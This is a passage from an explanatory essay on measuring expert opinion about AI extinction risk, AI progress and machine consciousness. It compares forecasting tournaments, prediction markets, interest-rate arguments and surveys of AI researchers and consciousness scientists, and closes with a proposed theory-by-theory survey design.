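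The best evidence for the method is an experiment in which Karger's team divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups to forecast short-run events. One group had no incentive, one could earn money for being right, and one could earn money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both did better than the group without. Trying to match superforecasters pushes people towards the truth only if the superforecasters are right, and they are good at forecasting short-run events.

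In the tournament, the people with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. The medians for the top fifth were 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though the second figure comes from only five people. Hadshar points out that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, whom they often knew. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, but this doesn't tell us whether they were wrong about AI.

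LEAP uses a related method for questions that are hard to resolve objectively. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. The institute first reported this expected share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

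*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted vote share isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. A LEAP author replied that using a crowd's later judgement is an established way to resolve such questions and lets the organisers reward accuracy. The critics were right about the reporting, though, and the institute had changed its wording by early December.

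Some algebra shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Let p be a panellist's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel who would choose "rapid" if it were, and b the share who would choose it anyway if it weren't. The expected share is:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

so p = (expected share − b) / (a − b)

Suppose 80% of a panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened, and 17% would see it even if it didn't. An expected share of 23% reporting rapid progress then implies that its probability is about 10%. If those figures are 70% and 3%, the same 23% implies a probability of about 30%. The expected share equals the probability only in special cases, such as when everyone on the panel is sure to recognise rapid progress and nobody would see it where it didn't exist.

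The post also argued that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, with AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and that this might lead people to expect more progress. The author replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than that scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Settling the point would require giving a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios.

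Organisers can avoid the first problem by asking for the probability that a majority will choose each option, as LEAP did in its 2026 question about AGI. But the panel still judges its own forecasts, and the result could depend on who has left by then.

### How money weights opinions

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 30 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to make 10 cents by buying, while someone who thinks it has a 20% chance expects to make 10 cents by selling. Their trades move the price until the amounts people want to buy and sell are equal.

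That price is an average of opinions, but weighted by money. Suppose each trader has wealth w and belief q, and bets so as to make their wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run (the Kelly rule). At a price of p, each wants to hold w × (q − p) / [p × (1 − p)] contracts, with a negative number meaning a bet against the event. These holdings must add up to zero, because every contract has a buyer and a seller. Solving for the price gives:

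p = Σ (w × q) / Σ w

Suppose 99 traders have $100 each and put the chance of an event at 10%, and one has $10,000 and puts it at 60%. The average in a poll would be 10.5%, while the market price would be 35%.

If the event doesn't happen, the rich trader loses about $3,800 to the others. The next time these traders disagree by the same amount, the price will be 25%. Markets therefore do something similar to performance weighting, but this takes many resolved contracts, and a single contract about 2050 won't provide that correction for decades.

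Traders are also an opt-in sample. They need spare money, legal access to the market and an interest in betting. Some of the best-informed people work for AI companies that may forbid them to trade on what they know. This self-selection matters less than in a survey if the aim is to find the truth, because a few well-informed traders with enough money can correct a price. But reporting a market price as the view of AI experts would be misleading, because the traders are anonymous and may include no experts.

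Forecasters on open platforms such as Metaculus don't bet money. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that Metaculus's community prediction combines the forecasts of all its users, and that the site also has a group of top professional forecasters. By May 2026 the best AI models were approaching the community's accuracy but were still well behind the professionals. Organisers of open platforms will increasingly have to ask how many of their forecasters consult the same few models, because those forecasts would share the models' errors.

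### Evidence on markets

Scientists have tested whether prediction markets can forecast which published findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences. Market prices above or below 50% correctly indicated the result 73% of the time. But trading added little beyond asking knowledgeable people, because the researchers who traded had also answered a survey, and its averages had a correlation of 0.56 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 for the market prices.

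Pavel Atanasov and colleagues ran a larger comparison for a 2017 paper. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 geopolitical events, either by trading or by stating probabilities in a poll with regular scores. Random assignment removed the usual difference between people who like to trade and people who don't. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll. But the poll was more accurate than the market when its participants worked in teams and the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and good forecasters, then pushed the combined probability away from 50%. The poll's advantage was greatest early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

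An organiser who can afford to recruit and score a panel therefore loses little by not using a market. Markets are more useful when someone else already runs one with plenty of money in it, on a question that will resolve within a year or so. In a thin market, where few people trade, one enthusiastic buyer can set the price, and the profit from correcting it may be too small to attract other traders.

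### Distant dates and extinction

A long wait for the payout distorts prices even in a busy market. Suppose traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the platform pays no interest on their stakes. A dollar paid in 24 years is worth 39 cents today, so someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening by then would pay at most 19.5 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it does.

Someone who wants to bet against an unlikely event has a similar problem. If the price is 10 cents, betting against the event costs 90 cents and returns at most $1. At 4% annual interest, 90 cents grows to $1 in about 2.7 years. If the deadline is later than that, even a person who is certain the event won't happen has no reason to bet against it and hold the bet to the end. Prices for unlikely, distant events can therefore stay too high indefinitely.

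If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, a claim that pays $1 in 18 years or more is worth less than 50 cents today, even to someone certain of winning. Two people certain of opposite outcomes therefore wouldn't trade if both planned to wait for the result, because together they have to put up the full dollar. Platforms can fix this by paying interest on stakes. Otherwise, people who trade distant contracts are mostly betting on what other traders will think in the near future.

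Paying interest doesn't fix markets on extinction. A contract that pays if humanity dies out is worthless to a selfish buyer, however likely extinction is, because the buyer would be dead. The opposite contract pays whenever its owner is alive to spend the money, so even someone who thought extinction had a 50% chance should be happy to bet against it. A price of 2% therefore would not mean that traders put the risk at 2%. Points on a platform like Metaculus have the same problem, since nobody could collect them after extinction. Its users' figure of 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100, which Hadshar lists alongside the tournament's results, is best treated as the result of an opinion poll that doesn't reward accuracy.

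### The argument from interest rates

Financial markets have much more money in them than prediction markets. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates already contained a forecast about AI. If people expected AI to make them far richer, they would want to save less and borrow more now. If they expected AI to kill them, they would have little reason to save either. Both beliefs should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). In a standard model:

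real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, g at 1.5% and almost no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2.5%. Expected growth of 10% a year would raise it to 11%, and a 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 7.5%. Actual real rates were far lower, so the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

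One objection is that the interest rate reflects the beliefs of whoever has the most money, as in the example of the rich trader. Much of the money in government bonds belongs to pension funds, insurers and central banks, which hold them for other reasons. If only a small minority of investors expects transformative AI, they may not be able to borrow enough to move the world's largest markets.

Another objection is that the prospect of AI could make people save more. A worker who expects to lose their job to a machine in ten years has good reason to save, and a wealthy investor may want to own as much as possible before the value of AI companies rises sharply. In the model, everyone gets richer together.

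The economists can reply that investors can profit before AI arrives. If interest rates are too low, someone who bets on a rise makes money as soon as other investors agree that rates should be higher. This is a good answer on rapid growth but a weaker one on extinction, because other investors might not agree until it is too late to spend the profits.

Interest rates can't settle the dispute between the tournament's experts and its superforecasters. Spread evenly over the years, the experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 adds 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate, while the superforecasters' 0.38% chance adds 0.005. Rates move by more than that difference on an ordinary day. At most, low rates are evidence that investors as a group don't expect very fast growth or a large danger soon.

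### Forecasts set against outcomes

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

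The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may have expected faster technological progress in general, which would have made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate.

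Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still showed no advantage over continuing the trend. Anyone running a panel should publish these two simple forecasts next to the experts' so readers can see what the experts add.

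LEAP's questions on AI progress are starting to have the same problem. In April 2026 the institute asked how long a software task an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The best model at the time could complete tasks of an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, only 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast for the end of the year.

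LEAP and ESPAI can be compared on mathematics because both asked about AI solving major problems. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems chosen in 2000, of which mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In October 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' ESPAI survey gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem of this kind by 2050. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

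Neither forecast was strictly wrong, because both allowed for an early solution. To see how surprised the forecasters should have been, suppose they thought a solution was equally likely in each year that the problems remained open. ESPAI's forecast then implies a chance of about 2.5% a year, and LEAP's about 6%. Each gives roughly a 7% chance of a solution by November 2026, because ESPAI's respondents made their forecast two years before LEAP's. LEAP's yearly rate is higher partly because its question was easier to satisfy, as it counted solutions that AI helped to find.

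Respondents to a survey with a 15% response rate and members of a carefully weighted panel of prominent experts both gave low odds to what happened, even though different people had volunteered for each. Better sampling wouldn't have prevented this error, because it can only bring a survey closer to what the profession thinks, and the profession seems to have been too cautious in its forecasts about mathematics.

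However, one event is weak evidence, and scoring it now introduces another selection effect. A question with a deadline in 2040 can be resolved in 2026 only if the event has happened. Suppose there are 100 such questions, and 60 of the events will occur by the deadline. Before 2040, every scorable question will have the answer "yes", so a person who said 90% to all of them will look better than one who correctly said 60%. The 40 questions that resolve "no" won't lower the first person's score until 2040. Organisers should therefore score forecasts only on questions whose deadlines have passed, or ask for separate probabilities for each year.

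### Does short-run accuracy carry over to extinction?

The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions and their beliefs about long-run risks, so accuracy on those questions gives little reason to favor either the worried or the unworried forecasters' views on AI. With 169 people, the institute could have missed a correlation of up to about 0.15, but a relationship that weak wouldn't be much of a guide.

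This result means that choosing the best short-run forecasters doesn't narrow the disagreement, so an organiser can't use forecasters' short-run records to decide between extinction risk estimates of 0.38% and 3%. Short-run skill may still help in judging extinction risk, but nobody can measure whether it does, because nobody knows the right answer.

Waiting to see what happens won't tell us much about whether the experts or the superforecasters were right either. The experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.0001%. Survival until 2030 would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.0002 to 1, and survival until 2100 by only 1.03 to 1. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this field offers slow feedback and few good proxies for long-run outcomes.

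The alternative is to find better short-run questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers should be informative about AI risk. The answers can at least show which side better understands the causes of the danger, as long as the two sides predict different answers.

Superforecasters and experts often give similar answers to short-term questions, or differ on questions that wouldn't settle their disagreement about catastrophic risk. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one as judges of AI progress. But the sceptics in the 2023 project already thought there was a 90% chance of powerful AI by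 2100, and their median forecast for an existential catastrophe was still about 0.1%.

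## Polling experts on machine minds

Events could one day show who was right about an AI catastrophe, but they may never show whether an AI has experiences, because researchers have no agreed test for experience. A system could behave exactly as everyone predicted for decades, and experts could remain as divided as they were before anyone built it.

### Questions without an answer key

Most ways of checking experts depend on finding out later who was right. Without an outcome, organisers can't score forecasts or weight experts by their performance, and prediction markets can't pay out. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers how likely people would be to recognise an AI system with subjective experience if one existed. The median answer was 60%.

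The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that companies will build thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, thinks agnosticism is the only justifiable position. McClelland argues that people who think consciousness requires biology and people who think it requires only the right functions both claim more than the evidence supports. If McClelland is right, a survey that demands a percentage collects intuitions and presents them as estimates. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) replies that a probability can help people decide when to take precautions, which is a good reason to ask for numbers but doesn't make them accurate.

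Forecasting sites avoid the problem by asking about opinions. Pablo (2019) asked Metaculus forecasters, in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, what percentage of philosophers would say that some future AI systems are conscious. The combined prediction of 59 forecasters was 52.7%, and the actual figure was 39.2%. A similar question is whether the philosopher David Chalmers will believe before 2030 that a conscious AI exists. A forecaster could answer all such questions correctly without knowing anything about what machines experience.

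The choice of experts matters even more than usual in polls about machine minds. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), experts disagree about what consciousness depends on. On functional theories, it depends on how a system processes information, so a computer could be conscious. On biological theories, it requires something that living bodies have and chips lack. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, whatever program the system runs, and its supporters conclude that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness.

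No single discipline covers the whole question. AI researchers know how the systems work, but few have studied theories of consciousness. At the 2025 meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC), only 6% of the attendees who reported their field were computer scientists.

### Caviola and Saad's 67 experts

The most detailed forecasts come from Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*. They surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They found participants through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and approached authors who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. In the questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios*, they asked people not to forward it but to suggest others who might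 be suitable. Their account of recruitment doesn't give the number of people invited or the number who declined, so readers can't calculate a response rate.

The median participant thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimate of the chance that one would be created by the end of a given period started at 4.5% for 2025 and rose to 20% for 2030. It was 40% for 2040, half for 2050 and 65% for the end of the century.

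These figures combine groups with quite different views. Caviola and Saad also asked participants to guess their own group's median for 2040:

| Group | People | Median chance of digital minds by 2040 | Average guess at that median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 35% | 33% |
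| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

The two groups with medians of about 50% supplied more than half the participants. The overall median of 40% would probably have been lower if fewer participants had come from those groups and more had been forecasters, though seven forecasters are too few to show what forecasters in general think.

The AI specialists' guess was 18 points too low. Caviola and Saad suggest that people who expect digital minds soon may have been more likely to take part, and that participants didn't allow for this when guessing. If the AI specialists were guessing what their profession thinks, the 18 points would roughly measure how much the volunteers differed from it. But the guess may also have been low because participants thought they knew something their peers didn't, or because their colleagues kept quiet about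 expecting digital minds soon.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are plausible or important. Their appendix supports this. They asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how connected they were to a community active on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the Alignment Forum, and at least half of the 52 who answered chose 7. Only two of the 67 participants worked in industry, although participants expected companies to produce most of the early digital minds.

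Caviola and Saad can't tell whether people joined these communities because they already took the idea seriously or came to take it seriously after joining. The same uncertainty applies to specialists in AI risk.

The survey also took a median of 68 minutes to complete, more than twice the 30 minutes estimated in its introduction. Nearly everyone answered the opening questions, but only 45 to 52 people answered most of the later ones about welfare and rights. For many of those later questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Someone who found that assumption absurd had little reason to continue, so the later results probably come from an even more sympathetic group.

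Caviola and Saad based part of participants' payment on how well they guessed their peers' answers, since nobody could check the forecasts' accuracy. The better guessers gave about the same probabilities as everyone else that digital minds are possible and that they will arrive by a given year. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone might guess well just by knowing who else had been invited.

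### Surveys with broader lists

Dreksler and colleagues drew 10,550 names at random from the list of authors that Grace and colleagues had compiled for ESPAI. In May 2024 they emailed an invitation that described the topic only as related to AI, and offered $50. Of the 9,407 people who received the email, 582 (6.2%) answered at least the first question. The team also asked the same questions of 825 US adults, chosen to match the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics.

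The 2020 PhilPapers survey went to 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. About 1,090 of them answered a question about which kinds of beings are conscious. The organisers had put that question to a random sixth of respondents, and the others who answered it had volunteered for extra questions.

Two teams have surveyed people who attend conferences on consciousness. *An academic survey on theoretical foundations* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 166 researchers at the 2018 and 2019 ASSC meetings. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) received 247 responses from 1,135 registrations at the 2025 ASSC meeting and a New York University conference on infant consciousness. An open internet survey is less useful for measuring expert opinion. Only about 40% of the 249 respondents to *An Informal Internet Survey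 on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (Michel, Fleming and colleagues, 2018) were experts.

| Survey | Who could answer | Response | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola and Saad, 2025 | People found through networks and contacts | 67 people, number invited not given | Chance that digital minds exist by a given year | Medians of 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100 |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues, drawn at random | 6.2% | Chance that an AI system has subjective experience by a given year | Medians of 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100 |
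| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | US adults in an online panel | Not comparable | Same | Medians of 5%, 30% and 60% |
| PhilPapers, 2020 | Philosophers in university departments | 23% | "For which groups are some members conscious?" | 3% chose current AI, 39% future AI |
| Francken and colleagues, 2018–19 | ASSC attendees who study consciousness | About 37% of 2018 attendees and 16% of 2019 attendees | Whether machines could have consciousness | 67% said definitely or probably yes |
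| Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2025 | People registered for two conferences | 22% | Almost the same as PhilPapers | 6% chose current AI, 39% future AI |

The last three rows give shares of people, and the others give probabilities, so 39% and 70% don't contradict each other. All the answers predate the AI models of 2026.

### Which differences selection could explain

Few people on any of these lists thought that the AI systems of the time were conscious. AI researchers' median estimate for 2024 was 1%, but their average was 12% because a minority gave much higher figures.

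The closest match is between Caviola and Saad's specialists and the randomly drawn AI researchers, who gave 65% and 70% for 2100. The surveys used different definitions, however, so this match doesn't rule out selection bias in Caviola and Saad's smaller survey. They told participants to consider only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed, while Dreksler's team set no such minimum. The stricter definition should lower the estimate, but a sample that favoured digital minds could have offset this. Caviola and Saad also counted brain simulations, which would raise their estimates.

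The AI researchers also gave nearly the same forecasts as the public. Their technical knowledge apparently made little difference, or it raised some forecasts and lowered others. Either way, their answers are weak evidence that studying AI helps anyone predict when machines will have experiences.

Suppose philosophers chose "future AI" if they thought conscious machines were more likely than not. 39% of philosophers chose it. At least half of the AI researchers who answered about fixed dates would have done the same, because half gave a probability of at least 70% for 2100. Selection could produce that gap if AI researchers who expect conscious machines were about 1.6 times as likely to respond as the others. The neutral invitation makes this less likely, although people could still quit after seeing the questions.

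The answer format is at least as good an explanation. In the PhilPapers survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI, 27% rejected or leaned against it, and the other 34% did neither. Among philosophers who took a side, 59% accepted or leaned towards it. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked people to tick boxes and offered no "agnostic" option for this question, so their results don't separate people who think future AI won't be conscious from those who don't know.

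Consciousness researchers seem to have become more sceptical of machine consciousness, which 67% of the ASSC sample favoured in 2018–19 and 41% in 2025. For selection alone to explain this, the response ratio would need to have been almost three times as high in the earlier survey. Changes in wording are a more likely cause. Francken's team asked whether machines could be conscious, while the later question was whether some future AI systems are conscious, which requires someone to build them. Caviola and Saad's participants also gave a lower figure for creation (73%) than for possibility (90%). Some researchers may have changed their minds after using chatbots, but the two surveys can't show how many.

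Differences between disciplines were modest in the 2025 conference survey. The figures for future AI were 43% among philosophers, 38% among neuroscientists and 33% among psychologists, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

These surveys are not fully independent, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Chalmers co-ran the PhilPapers survey, co-wrote the survey of AI researchers and the 2025 conference survey, and took part in Caviola and Saad's. Caviola worked on both surveys that asked for probabilities by year. Shared definitions make results easier to compare, but a definition that misleads respondents in one survey will probably mislead them in the others.

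### Signatures about consciousness

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. News reports had presented the theory as a leading one after an experiment compared it with a rival. The signatories argued that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's central claims, and worried that the theory could influence decisions about coma patients and AI. Chalmers replied that the theory had many problems, but that calling it pseudoscience was like dropping a nuclear bomb on a regional dispute. In 2025 the theory's founder, Giulio Tononi, and colleagues answered a fuller version of the criticism and described the dispute as a clash between two paradigms.

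Like the open letters on AI risk, this letter shows that some qualified people hold a view, but not what share of the field they make up. Some signatories had developed rival theories. Francken and colleagues had surveyed researchers a few years earlier, and 45% of them called the theory promising.

Support for integrated information theory was 26% in 2025, but this is poor evidence that the letter changed people's minds. Among ASSC respondents, support for higher-order theories fell from 54% to 23%, and for predictive processing from 61% to about 32%. The earlier survey asked people to rate each theory separately, while the later one asked them to tick the most promising, which probably lowered most of the figures. Integrated information theory kept a larger share of its earlier support than either rival.

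The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, published in April 2024, began with about 40 signatories and later had more than 500. It states that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of consciousness in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It adds that people should consider this possibility when making decisions that affect animals.

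Such cautious wording lets people with very different views sign the same text. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 35% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consciousness in flies, and 38% rejected or leaned against it. Someone in the second group could still sign, since they can think flies probably aren't conscious but accept that they might be. The signatures show that hundreds of people, many of them specialists, consider the possibility worth acting on, but not that most scientists think insects are conscious. The declaration makes no claim about AI, but a similarly worded statement about AI could attract plenty of signatures from people who put the chance of AI consciousness at 5%.

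### Subjects a questionnaire leaves out

A survey can also leave out machine minds. The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks had no category for harm to AI systems and excluded AI welfare from its figures. Its severity ratings could not have reflected such harm even if every panellist had expected AI systems to suffer on a vast scale. The absence of AI welfare from the study's worst risks is therefore not evidence that experts think it unimportant.

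Caviola and Saad's definition excludes people at the other end of the debate. They asked participants not to use any notion of subjective experience that makes it controversial whether anything has such experience. This prevents confusion, but it leaves no natural answer for illusionists, who think subjective experience in the philosophers' sense is a kind of illusion. In the 2025 conference survey, 14% of respondents named illusionist theories among the most promising. One of Caviola and Saad's participants also suggested that there may be no fact of the matter about whether digital minds are possible, a view that can't be expressed as a percentage.

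Question formats can also exclude the answer "never". In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, half the respondents were given fixed probabilities that an AI system would have subjective experience and had to name a year for each. Asked separately, AI researchers gave a median probability of 10%, and an average of 29%, that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. The average was so much higher because some were nearly certain of it. The organisers point out that the years given in the first format may therefore be too early.

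### Sampling and reporting by theory

When experts disagree about what consciousness is, the median of their forecasts can depend on a few people. Suppose 51 of 100 experts hold a functional theory and put the chance of conscious AI by 2050 at 60%, while the other 49 hold a biological theory and put it at 2%. The median is 60%. If two people move from the first group to the second, the median drops to 2%. The average only falls from about 32% to 30%, but none of the experts holds a view close to either figure.

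A more informative survey would separate people's confidence in each theory from what they think the theory implies:

overall probability = Σ P(theory is true) × P(AI is conscious | theory is true)

Suppose two panels agree completely about what each theory implies, but have different confidence in the theories:

| Theory | Chance of conscious AI by 2050 if the theory is true | Panel A's confidence in the theory | Panel B's confidence in the theory |
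|---|---|---|---|
| Functional theories | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Biological theories | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| Integrated information theory | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Overall chance | | 43% | 20% |

A newspaper could report that the panels disagree by a factor of two about AI, even though they disagree only about consciousness. The table also shows that if organisers accept the 2023 letter and leave out integrated information theory, Panel B's overall figure rises from 20% to 24% without anyone learning anything new about machines.

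*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* assesses the evidence about an AI system separately under each of several perspectives on consciousness, then combines the results, weighting each by how plausible experts rate that perspective. Overall, the evidence counted against consciousness in large language models, though not decisively, and under some perspectives it counted in favour. The separate results are more useful than the combined one because readers can apply their own weights to them.

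Organisers could run a survey along these lines:

1. Choose the theories in advance, and group them by what they imply about computers. Include at least one that rules out conscious computers and one that allows them.
2. List researchers who have published on each theory, including its critics, and draw a random sample from each list. Record how many people on each list decline, so that readers can see whether one camp stayed away.
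3. Ask everyone to divide 100 points among the theories, with options for "a theory nobody has thought of yet" and "there is no fact of the matter".
4. Name a particular system or a date, and ask how likely consciousness would be if each theory were true. Let people answer that they can't say.
5. Publish the answers for each theory as a full distribution, along with the number of people who declined to give a probability.

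Organisers should use points because most researchers don't belong to a single camp. In the survey by Francken and colleagues, 61% of respondents found between three and nine of the ten theories promising. Support for the theories fell into three clusters, but organisers shouldn't simply use those as their groups. One cluster included both integrated information theory and local recurrency theory, which ties consciousness to feedback loops in sensory processing, and the two could easily imply different conclusions about the same machine.

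Drawing equal numbers from each list over-represents theories with few supporters, so the sample can't show how popular each theory is. To measure popularity, organisers need a separate random sample of the whole field. They should also ask engineers instead of philosophers factual questions about the systems, such as whether a model feeds its outputs back into earlier stages of processing.

Selection still affects this procedure, because the choice of experts influences how much weight each theory gets. Theories may also be too vague to apply clearly to machines. Two supporters of global workspace theory, the view that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast throughout the brain, might disagree about whether a language model does anything equivalent. If the answers for one theory run from 5% to 90%, its supporters disagree about what it implies for machines, and averaging their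 answers would hide this.

The theories of consciousness that experts favour may also explain less about their views on AI than defenders of those theories expect. Biological theories were the most popular at the 2025 conference on infant consciousness, while ASSC attendees preferred global workspace theory. Yet 37% of the first group and 41% of the second chose future AI systems as conscious. Many respondents ticked several theories, which may have blurred the difference between the groups. But some may have made up their minds about machines before they chose a theory. Organisers could test this by asking half the sample about AI before the questions on theories and the other half afterwards.
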